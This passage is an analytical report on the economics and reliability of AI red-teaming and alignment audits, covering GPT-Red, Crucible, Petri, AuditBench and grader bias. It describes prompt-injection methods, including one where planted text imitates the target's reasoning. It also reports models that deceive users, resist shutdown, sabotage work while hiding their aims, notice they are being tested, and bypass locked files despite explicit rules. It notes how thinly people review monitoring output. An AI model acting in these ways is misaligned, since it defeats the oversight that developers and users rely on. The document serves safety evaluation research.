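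Wallace and colleagues refer to an average attack success rate, so the 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human attack. If OpenAI took the human attacks from the full collection that Dziemian and colleagues kept, only 4% of them originally succeeded against GPT-5.1, and people developed the rest against other models, while GPT-Red could refine its attacks on the target.

A typical attack from a public competition is also a weak standard for comparison. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. A company hiring red-teamers would want those people, and the comparison doesn't show how GPT-Red would do against them.

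Much of GPT-Red's advantage may come from testing its attacks on the target rather than from its special training. GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model that OpenAI trained further to make GPT-Red, roughly matched the human result when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. A company that can't afford to train its own attacker could get part of the benefit by letting an ordinary model test its drafts on the target.

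GPT-5.1 was also an old target by July 2026. GPT-Red's success rate in the same arena fell below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 by replaying the human attacks from 2025. The grader marked one as successful, but a person who checked it found that the grader was wrong. The replay doesn't show how well people would do with new attacks written for GPT-5.6.

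OpenAI ran the whole comparison itself. The paper by Wallace and colleagues, published in July 2026, explains the training in detail, but OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test without the company's help. They can run other automated attackers in the same scenarios, because Dziemian and colleagues published their evaluation software.

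There is some evidence from outside the arena that GPT-Red can successfully attack a live product built by another company. An AI agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of it and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This was only one system, and OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of it.

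### An earlier comparison: Crucible

The comparison in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, mentioned in the first section, uses data from Crucible, a platform owned by the security company Dreadnode. Dreadnode's staff also wrote the paper. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user had to extract a secret string from a protected model, so the platform could check success automatically.

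The paper counts each user's work on one challenge as a single case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases that involved automation and 47.6% of those done by hand. According to the abstract, 5.2% of users automated, but that figure matches the share of cases (347 of about 6,600). Users succeeded in 63.1% of the 187 cases that mixed automated and manual work, and in 76.9% of the 160 that relied on automation alone.

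Users chose whether to automate, so the two groups may differ in skill and determination. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* also sorted sessions in a way that favours automation. It first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to refine the labels. Someone who tried five times and lost interest therefore counts as a manual failure. People seldom automate easy challenges, which biases the comparison in the other direction. On one hard challenge, none of the 17 people working by hand succeeded, while nine of the 16 who automated did.

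Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. On another challenge, a person thought of presenting the request as a riddle and needed only 12 attempts. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated sessions, partly because the manual users solved the easier challenges.

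Crucible's automated users could be people running simple scripts, so the study provides little evidence about a trained attacker like GPT-Red. But persistence seems to matter for both. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that it is extremely persistent in refining an attack once it has found one, and very good at working out which version is most effective.

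### What a failure found by people costs

The public competition gives a rough price for human red-teaming of $4.63 per successful attack. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and the prize pool was $40,000.

That price is misleadingly low because many of the successes were near-copies of one another. Of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept, 63 used variations of a single template. They kept an average of seven attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which implies that people broke about 380 combinations, at about $105 in prizes each. Many attacks also didn't work again when the organisers reran them on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, although at least half did.

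The prizes don't cover the organisers' work or most of the participants' time. If each attempt took two minutes and the company paid participants $100 an hour, the notional rate PaperBench used for its experts, the cost per successful attempt would depend heavily on how robust the model is.

| Way of counting | Attempts per success | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes only, every successful attack | 31 | $4.63 |
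| Prizes only, each combination of model and scenario | Not applicable | About $105 |
| Paid time, all 13 models | 31 | About $105 |
| Paid time, Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts succeeded) | 12 | About $39 |
| Paid time, Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts succeeded) | 200 | About $667 |

The two $105 figures match by coincidence. The two-minute figure is a guess, and doubling it would double the last three rows. Whatever the true time, an attack on the most robust model took about 17 times as much effort as one on the least robust, so human red-teaming becomes more expensive as models become more robust.

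Other competitions pay in a similar way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, offered the seven highest-scoring people a total of $14,600, including $8,000 for first place. It paid another $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Software judged the attacks, but human judges handled appeals.

Competitions are cheap partly because most entrants earn little or nothing. But a company has to pay red-teamers for their hours, whether or not they find anything, if it needs particular experts, wants them to sign confidentiality agreements or has to finish by a fixed date.

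### A large fixed cost and a second use for the attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but they don't say what it cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the run cost $20 million and each successful attack then costs $1.

If OpenAI used GPT-Red to produce only as many successful attacks as the competition did, each would cost about $2,300. Human red-teamers cost $105 per successful attack, and GPT-Red becomes cheaper than them only above about 190,000 successes. A company that just wants to test a model before launch doesn't need that many, so it would do better to hire people or use a model not trained for red-teaming, such as GPT-5.5.

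OpenAI also used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which learned to resist them, and it had trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Training needs far more examples than testing. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on only a few attacks can learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. People can write prompts in bulk. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a competition that collected 600,000 from 2,800 people. But attacks on old models become less useful as models improve, and a company would have to run a new competition every time its model learned to resist the last set.

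So OpenAI probably built GPT-Red to get a supply of new attacks that adapt as the defenders improve, rather than to save on red-teamers' wages. People couldn't provide that supply at any realistic price. In the cost condition from the first section, most of the benefit comes from fewer failures after release (m × L), because the attacks help fix the model as well as test it.

The same double use makes GPT-Red a less reliable test of the models it helped to train. OpenAI's post says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released version, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model directly. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on strong attacks, datasets and the whole field of agentic coding, all of which they had kept out of its training. Its success rate in resisting attacks on these tests ranged from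 just over 50% to 89%. The tests were deliberately difficult, but they give a better idea of how GPT-5.6 would handle new kinds of attack.

Even for an AI attacker, a model's failures are expensive to find once they are rare. At a success rate of 0.05%, GPT-Red needs an average of 2,000 attempts for each success. If an attempt costs 50 cents, each success costs $1,000, more than the illustrative price of a human success against Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, so part of the fixed cost will recur.

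### The cost of waiting

Delaying a launch can cost a developer far more than either kind of red-teamer. Suppose a new model will bring in $5 billion a year, or about $96 million a week. A three-week competition that holds up the launch would cost $288 million in delayed sales, over 7,000 times the $40,000 prize pool. If GPT-Red really cost $20 million, it would pay for itself by bringing the launch forward by a day and a half.

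The true loss is usually smaller because some customers will buy later and revenue isn't profit. At a 50% margin, losing every sale for a week would cost $48 million in profit. The delay costs most when a competitor can take the customers for good or when the model will soon be obsolete. A developer can shorten the wait by having people test early versions while training continues. GPT-Red has an advantage here because it attacks the model during training, so its testing doesn't hold back a finished product.

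These sums give developers a strong reason to keep testing short. The four-day test of OpenAI's Astra model reported by NPR was 16 business days shorter than evaluators often need. For the hypothetical $5 billion model, those 16 days would be worth about $308 million in sales. The developer would see that cost immediately, but not the cost of a missed failure.

Automated red-teaming can make a short testing period safer, since it can run many more attacks in the same four days. But it can make a short period look sufficient when it isn't, because an outside expert may need several days to understand a new model before thinking of an attack that nobody has specified.

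### Why OpenAI still uses people

OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues explain in a footnote to their paper that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

During GPT-Red's training, the training program set the harmful goal and the place where the attack would go, and GPT-Red's reward depended on achieving that goal. This works well for known kinds of failure, such as leaking a password or deleting a folder, because OpenAI can write a check for each in advance. But it doesn't reward GPT-Red for reporting strange behavior unrelated to its assigned goal. When human red-teamers tried the speech mode of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, they found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. A program could have checked for this only after somebody had thought of it.

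GPT-Red looks for failures that an attacker causes, so it is likely to miss a model that deceives its user without being provoked. Auditing agents, which the next section covers, look for that kind of behaviour.

GPT-Red seems able to invent new methods within its field, which is an advance on earlier automated red-teamers. The ones described in OpenAI's earlier post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that failed. In OpenAI's best example, an early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack in which the planted text imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. This attack worked on GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time.

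Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers discovered this method at around the same time, and participants in the 2025 competition also used it. It had the highest success rate of the strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified there, but still succeeded in only 4.3% of attempts across all models. GPT-Red's contribution may have been to turn the idea into a far more effective attack.

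Developers have continued to pay for human attacks since GPT-Red appeared. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the public arena had run five more times by August 2026. Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty that awards people prizes for prompt injections that work on complete commercial agent systems.

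## Automated alignment audits with Petri

An alignment audit looks mainly for harmful behaviour that occurs without an attacker, such as a model lying to its user or switching off the software that monitors it. A researcher who does this by hand has to invent a situation, build the files and tools for the model to use, question it over many turns and read the results. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, open-source software that gives most of this work to AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built it on Inspect, the UK government's testing framework.

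### How an audit works

People do the first and last steps of a Petri audit, and AI models do the two in between:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph long, which describes a situation and often the behaviour to look for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hospital administrator asks the target (the model under test) to review a complex case. A memo among the patient files reveals that the hospital will shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments. The target could disable the monitoring by editing a configuration file.
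2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's instructions, invents its tools, plays the user and makes up a result each time the target uses a tool. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. A judge model, which is Petri's name for its AI grader, reads the transcript. It first picks out quotations as evidence, which makes it less likely to invent details. It then writes a summary and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
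4. A person sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones.

Petri can save researchers a lot of hands-on time. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on how far models rely on their written reasoning. A few months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes, although by then they already knew how the experiment should work.

The software is free, but users pay for the models that run it. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, running all the built-in seeds takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount in model providers' fees. There are more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns each. Users also have to write seeds for the behaviours that concern them. Anthropic recommends that, before running the judge on a large scale, users check it against a small set of transcripts that people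 have read. Writing seeds and checking the judge both count towards F, the fixed cost of the AI route in the cost condition.

### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both auditor and judge. Each auditor ran every seed once against each target, which produced 555 transcripts per target. All five judges then scored every transcript, which produced 2,775 scores per target.

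The pilot produced 7,770 transcripts, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. At 15 minutes each, a person would need over 1,900 hours, or about a working year, to review them all, so reading would have become the new bottleneck without an AI judge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic considered concerning. These scores are useful only for comparing models. For example, many of the seeds aren't designed to elicit deception, so a model's average deception score depends on the mix of seeds.

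The auditors and judges were also sometimes unreliable. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. As a judge, o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts. Anthropic averaged the results over all 25 auditor-judge pairs, partly because a judge may favour models from its own family, which the next section covers.

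In an experiment on whistleblowing, researchers and Petri did different parts of the work. Researchers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, acting as an agent inside an invented company, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They suspected that four factors influenced this behaviour and used Petri to vary each one. In some versions the company did nothing wrong. For instance, it dumped clean water into the ocean, which its own documents described as safe. Models still sometimes tried to report it, which suggests that they were partly responding to how the story was set up. Petri could produce the variations in bulk, but the researchers had to notice the pattern and think of testing it with harmless acts.

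Anthropic's researchers found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and audit strategies from scratch, though good at turning one seed into many variants. A seed that only asked the auditor to make the target attempt blackmail was too vague to give realistic results. Newer models may be better at this. But Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published three months later, reports that the developers still spent most of their time on seeds listing behaviours and scenarios worth testing, drawing on real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues.

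### From Anthropic to Meridian Labs

Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, including some on collusion between AI agents and on conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Anthropic ran the enlarged set of 181 with two auditors and three judges, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. This run covered more situations than the pilot but used fewer transcripts.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

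Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* dates the transfer to 7 May 2026. Anthropic reasoned that people across the industry would find the results more credible if no AI developer controlled the tool. In the cost condition, the transfer is an attempt to reduce B, the cost of not being believed. It can reduce B only partly, because a developer that audits its own model with a neutral tool still chooses the seeds, decides which transcripts to read and writes the report.

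### How often auditing agents find planted faults

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may be poor. Researchers can tell which by planting a fault in a model and checking whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it finds it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four human teams investigated a model with a hidden goal, and three found it.

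Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same game to an AI agent. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Pooling the agents' findings helped less than it might have. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, four attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling "many" agents succeeded only 42% of the time, which suggests either that the agents tended to make the same mistakes or that the program combining their findings often failed to select the right answer.

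Even the 42% may be too high, because Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. The agent also relied on tools for inspecting a model's internals and searching its training data, which outside auditors seldom have. The human result is uncertain too, since it comes from only four teams. But researchers can rerun the agent as often as they like, while people can play the game only once because they then know the answer.

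The same study tested two other agents. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and in 88% of runs its test separated models with that behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours but left people with many transcripts to review.

A single hidden goal is a narrow test of an auditing agent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include deferring to users even when they are wrong, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of hiding it.

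Researchers planted a behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess to the behaviour. One method trained it only to imitate evasive answers, while the other also penalised confessions.

The auditing agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. This tool used another model to write many fragments of text, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. In these continuations, the target sometimes revealed things it had learned to hide in conversation.

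The agent's success rate varied greatly with how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and learned concealment only from evasive answers. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from conversations and were also penalised for confessing. The best tool helped mostly on the models trained on documents, where the agent succeeded in over 80% of runs. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

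These rates can't predict how often an agent would find a fault in a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type of training best resembles how future models will acquire faults, and faults that arise by accident may leave fewer traces than planted ones. A stronger auditing agent might do better than Haiku 4.5. Ten guesses is generous, though, because somebody running a real audit would have to check the wrong ones.

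Giving the agent access to summaries of Petri transcripts as extra evidence lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and the agent spent time on ideas from the summaries instead of asking its own questions. An auditor that runs only the default seeds could therefore miss faults that a few simple questions would reveal. However, the agent detected the model's deference to users more often with the summaries, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 without Petri.

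### Targets that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Petri's transcripts often contain clues that the conversation is a test. In one, the messages were dated 2024, before some targets' training data ended, so those models could tell that the conversation wasn't live. The auditors also wrote in a recognisable style, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people chatting to AI systems and asking almost six times as many questions per message.

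Petri 2.0's developers rewrote the old seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible message before the target sees it. On Claude models, the rate at which targets said they suspected a test fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes. The new seeds alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. But a target can suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence on how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicion.

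The added realism also made some tests less effective. The developers made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with ordinary material, and some targets then overlooked them. Their scores for taking drastic action without being asked went down, but some of them may have missed the opportunity rather than declined it.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on what the target said. They gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and recorded how often it mistook the audit for the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do this half the time. For standard Petri audits of cheating on programming tasks, the rate was 4.6%. When the auditor had access to real instructions,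 tools and code, it rose to 32.8%. The target cheated about as often as before, so in this case the artificial setting doesn't seem to have distorted the result much.

The same materials helped little in a scenario where the target learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. At first, these audits almost never passed as real. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Dangerous situations look like tests because they are unusual, so it is hardest to make audits realistic for the behaviour that matters most.

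*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual prompts were hard to distinguish from those of real users, but giving the generator to a Petri auditor didn't make the complete audits more realistic. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* documents an add-on that changes the setting rather than the prompts. It runs the target inside the software that the target uses in deployment, with its real instructions and tools.

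### Continuing real sessions

Another remedy is to start from a real conversation, so the auditor has to invent much less. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 sessions from a public collection, in which programmers had worked with a coding agent. A model chose a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor then continued it for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a test situation. A judge read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut.

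The experiment covered three situations and three recent models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 900 audits. An AI judge compared a sample of the audits with other real sessions and chose the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time, so continuing them as audits reduced realism very little. It chose audits that Petri built from scratch for the same situations 29% of the time. The target's output raised the possibility of a test in five of the 900 audits, but never concluded that it was in one.

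The audits also tested what targets did when a file they needed to edit was locked. Depending on the model, they tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. They may only have been trying to fix what looked like a broken permission, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing this completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions.

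This method needs a supply of real sessions, and so far the evidence covers only coding. The realism comparison used only ten of the sessions. In some audits the target never came across the opportunity to misbehave, a problem Petri 2.0 also had with its subtler scenarios. The auditor and the judges were the same small DeepSeek model, which might have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

To check the judges, a person reviewed 30 of the audits without seeing the verdicts. The reviewer agreed with two of the judges on every case the reviewer could decide. The third judge looked for targets that edited files when the user had only asked a question, and the reviewer would have confirmed only about 55% of its flags. The disputed edits changed only comments or documentation. The reviewer considered them harmless, but the rubric counted every edit, and Lim and Neo kept that strict rule. A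 buyer who cares only about consequential edits would consider nearly half of these flags false alarms, even though the judge followed its instructions.

### Auditors that refuse

Song and Qi (2026) point out in *ANCHOR* that ordinary auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user in catastrophic scenarios, so audits underestimate the risk.

An auditor's refusal can look like good behaviour by the target, because the target never receives the dangerous request and the judge has nothing to score. Evaluators should therefore count the auditor's refusals separately and treat those seeds as untested. Meridian Labs also warns that, even when the auditor is willing, model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, evaluators may need human testers or special access from the provider.

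### Reading the worst transcripts

After an audit produces its transcripts, someone has to decide how many of them people should read. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this step at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models. An internal version of Petri then audited all five with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds.

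The automated report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which model was which. He identified all five correctly, mainly by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

The judge had almost always scored individual acts of sabotage correctly, but a few clear cases among thousands of transcripts barely changed the average scores. The two harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out from their scores alone. None of them had learned to hide its aims, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a model that had. Even so, it is good evidence for having people read the worst transcripts instead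 of relying on a summary.

To illustrate what this kind of triage saves, suppose an audit produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a real failure. The AI judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 18 of the 20 failures and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless transcripts. Each transcript costs $0.20 for the AI to read and $25 for a human to read.

People then have to read about 218 transcripts, one in twelve of which contains a failure. The AI readings cost $2,000 and the human readings $5,440, or about $7,400 in total, while having people read every transcript would cost $250,000. Triage therefore saves about $243,000 but misses two failures. If people never miss a failure, having them read everything is worth the extra money only if each missed failure costs more than about $121,000.

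A lower specificity gives people more false alarms to read, but it has to fall a long way before the answer changes much.

| Specificity | Transcripts people read | Total cost of triage | All-human reading pays if a missed failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 68 | $3,700 | $123,000 |
| 98% | 218 | $7,400 | $121,000 |
| 90% | 1,016 | $27,400 | $111,000 |
| 80% | 2,014 | $52,400 | $99,000 |
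| 50% | 5,008 | $127,200 | $61,000 |

The judge's sensitivity matters far more. If it caught only half of the failures, triage would miss ten, and having humans read everything would be cheaper overall once each missed failure cost more than about $24,000.

If people overlook 10% of the failures in whatever they read, all-human reading misses two of the 20, while triage misses 3.8 on average, because people also overlook some of the failures that the judge flagged. The difference shrinks to 1.8, and the break-even cost rises to about $135,000. If people overlook half of the failures, the break-even cost is about $243,000.

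The result is different if people read a short list more carefully than a long one. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 transcripts take 2,500 hours to read, and one in 500 contains a failure, or 20 in total. The 218 flagged transcripts take about 54 hours. If people miss 10% of failures in the long list and none in the short one, both methods miss two failures, because two were never flagged, and having people read every transcript has no advantage. If they miss more than 10% in the long list, triage is cheaper and finds more failures.

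For a large developer, $121,000 is not much, since a serious failure that forced it to withdraw a model for a week could cost far more. But because Petri's judge gives scores, the developer can read more than 218 transcripts without reading all of them. Suppose that a lower cut-off raises sensitivity to 99% and reduces specificity to 80%. People would read about 2,000 transcripts, the total cost would be about $52,400, and the expected number of missed failures would fall from 2 to 0.2. Finding each extra failure would cost about $25,000. Having people read every transcript would then save money only if a missed failure cost more than about $990,000.

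The judge's sensitivity is hard to measure. In the original example, a developer could pay people $12,500 to read 500 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, and the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including either of the two missed failures. Planting known failures, as Treutlein and colleagues did, measures sensitivity much more cheaply, provided the planted failures resemble real ones.

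These calculations cover only failures that appear in the transcripts. If no seed led to the relevant situation, the target recognised the test, or the auditor refused to perform its role, people could read all 10,000 transcripts and still find nothing. At $100 an hour, the $243,000 that triage saves would pay for about 2,400 hours of work on better seeds and more realistic scenarios. Unless the judge performs very poorly, that is probably a better use of the money than reading the remaining transcripts.

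## AI models that grade their own family

The strongest graders available to a developer testing its newest model usually include its own previous models. But these are also likely to resemble the model under test. If the old and new models share a blind spot, the grader will pass the failures the developer most needs to find.

### Claude as a judge of Claude

Anthropic has used auditing agents in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, since Claude 4. In the Petri pilot, two of the five judges were Claude models and one of the targets was the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's models were judging their successor. Two of the other judges were OpenAI models and one was a Google model, while the developers of Grok 4 and Kimi K2 had no models among the judges.

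Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured their own family. Averaging over five judges reduces this bias but does not remove it. If both Claude judges scored Claude's misbehaviour 10 points too low and the other three were fair, the average would be 4 points too low. The two models with the best results came from the families with two judges each, and the three that Anthropic singled out for deceiving users came from families with one judge or none. A real difference between the models could produce the same pattern. Excluding judges from each target's own family would show how much of the gap remains.

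In September 2026, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings draw on Slack messages and other internal records. They use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

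Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The 26% depends heavily on how they separated AL3 from AL4, because they rated about 64% of the work AL3. If they wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true figure would be about 19%.

People could check this fairly cheaply by rating a random sample of 1,000 tasks by hand, which would give a margin of error of about three points and cost $50,000 at $50 a task. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also believes other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have a third party validate it.

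People review even less in Anthropic's monitoring of its research agents. An automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of them. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which people see about one in every one to two million. They will almost never see a failure that the automated monitors can't recognise.

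### What outside reviewers reported

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claims about the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR doubted the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

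Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very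 unsure how to interpret it. An outside review like this reduces B, the loss from not being believed, only for readers who trust METR's judgement.

### Higher marks for similar models

Using another company's model as the grader reduces own-family bias less than a developer might expect, because models from different companies can also be very similar.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

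**(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

The expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree given their accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more often than expected.

Nine open models judged free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam-style questions, without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions measured each model's accuracy. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. Adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On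 the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

This could happen in at least one simple way. A judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and rejects a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found both effects when they graded models against another model's answers. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

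When an older model judges its successor, it marks down some correct answers that it would get wrong itself and gives credit for mistakes that both models make. A developer can't tell which effect is larger without human labels, so Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model separately.

### Why a second grader may add little

Suppose a developer worries about its grader's blind spots and adds another, so that a failure gets through only if both graders miss it. If each misses a share *m* of the failures and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

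**m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

If two graders each miss a fraction m of failures and their errors are independent, both miss the same failure in m² of cases. That share is higher when their errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance predicts. For example, if each grader misses 10% of failures, both miss 1% of failures when their errors are independent and 6.4% when the correlation is 0.6. Out of every 100 failures that the first grader misses, an independent second grader would catch 90, but the correlated one would catch only 36.

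The benefit shrinks further with each added grader. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are faulty, and each grader costs $0.20 per answer, or $20,000 for the whole set. The table assumes that some failures are harder than others for every grader to catch, that every pair of graders has a correlation of 0.6, and that false alarms cost nothing.

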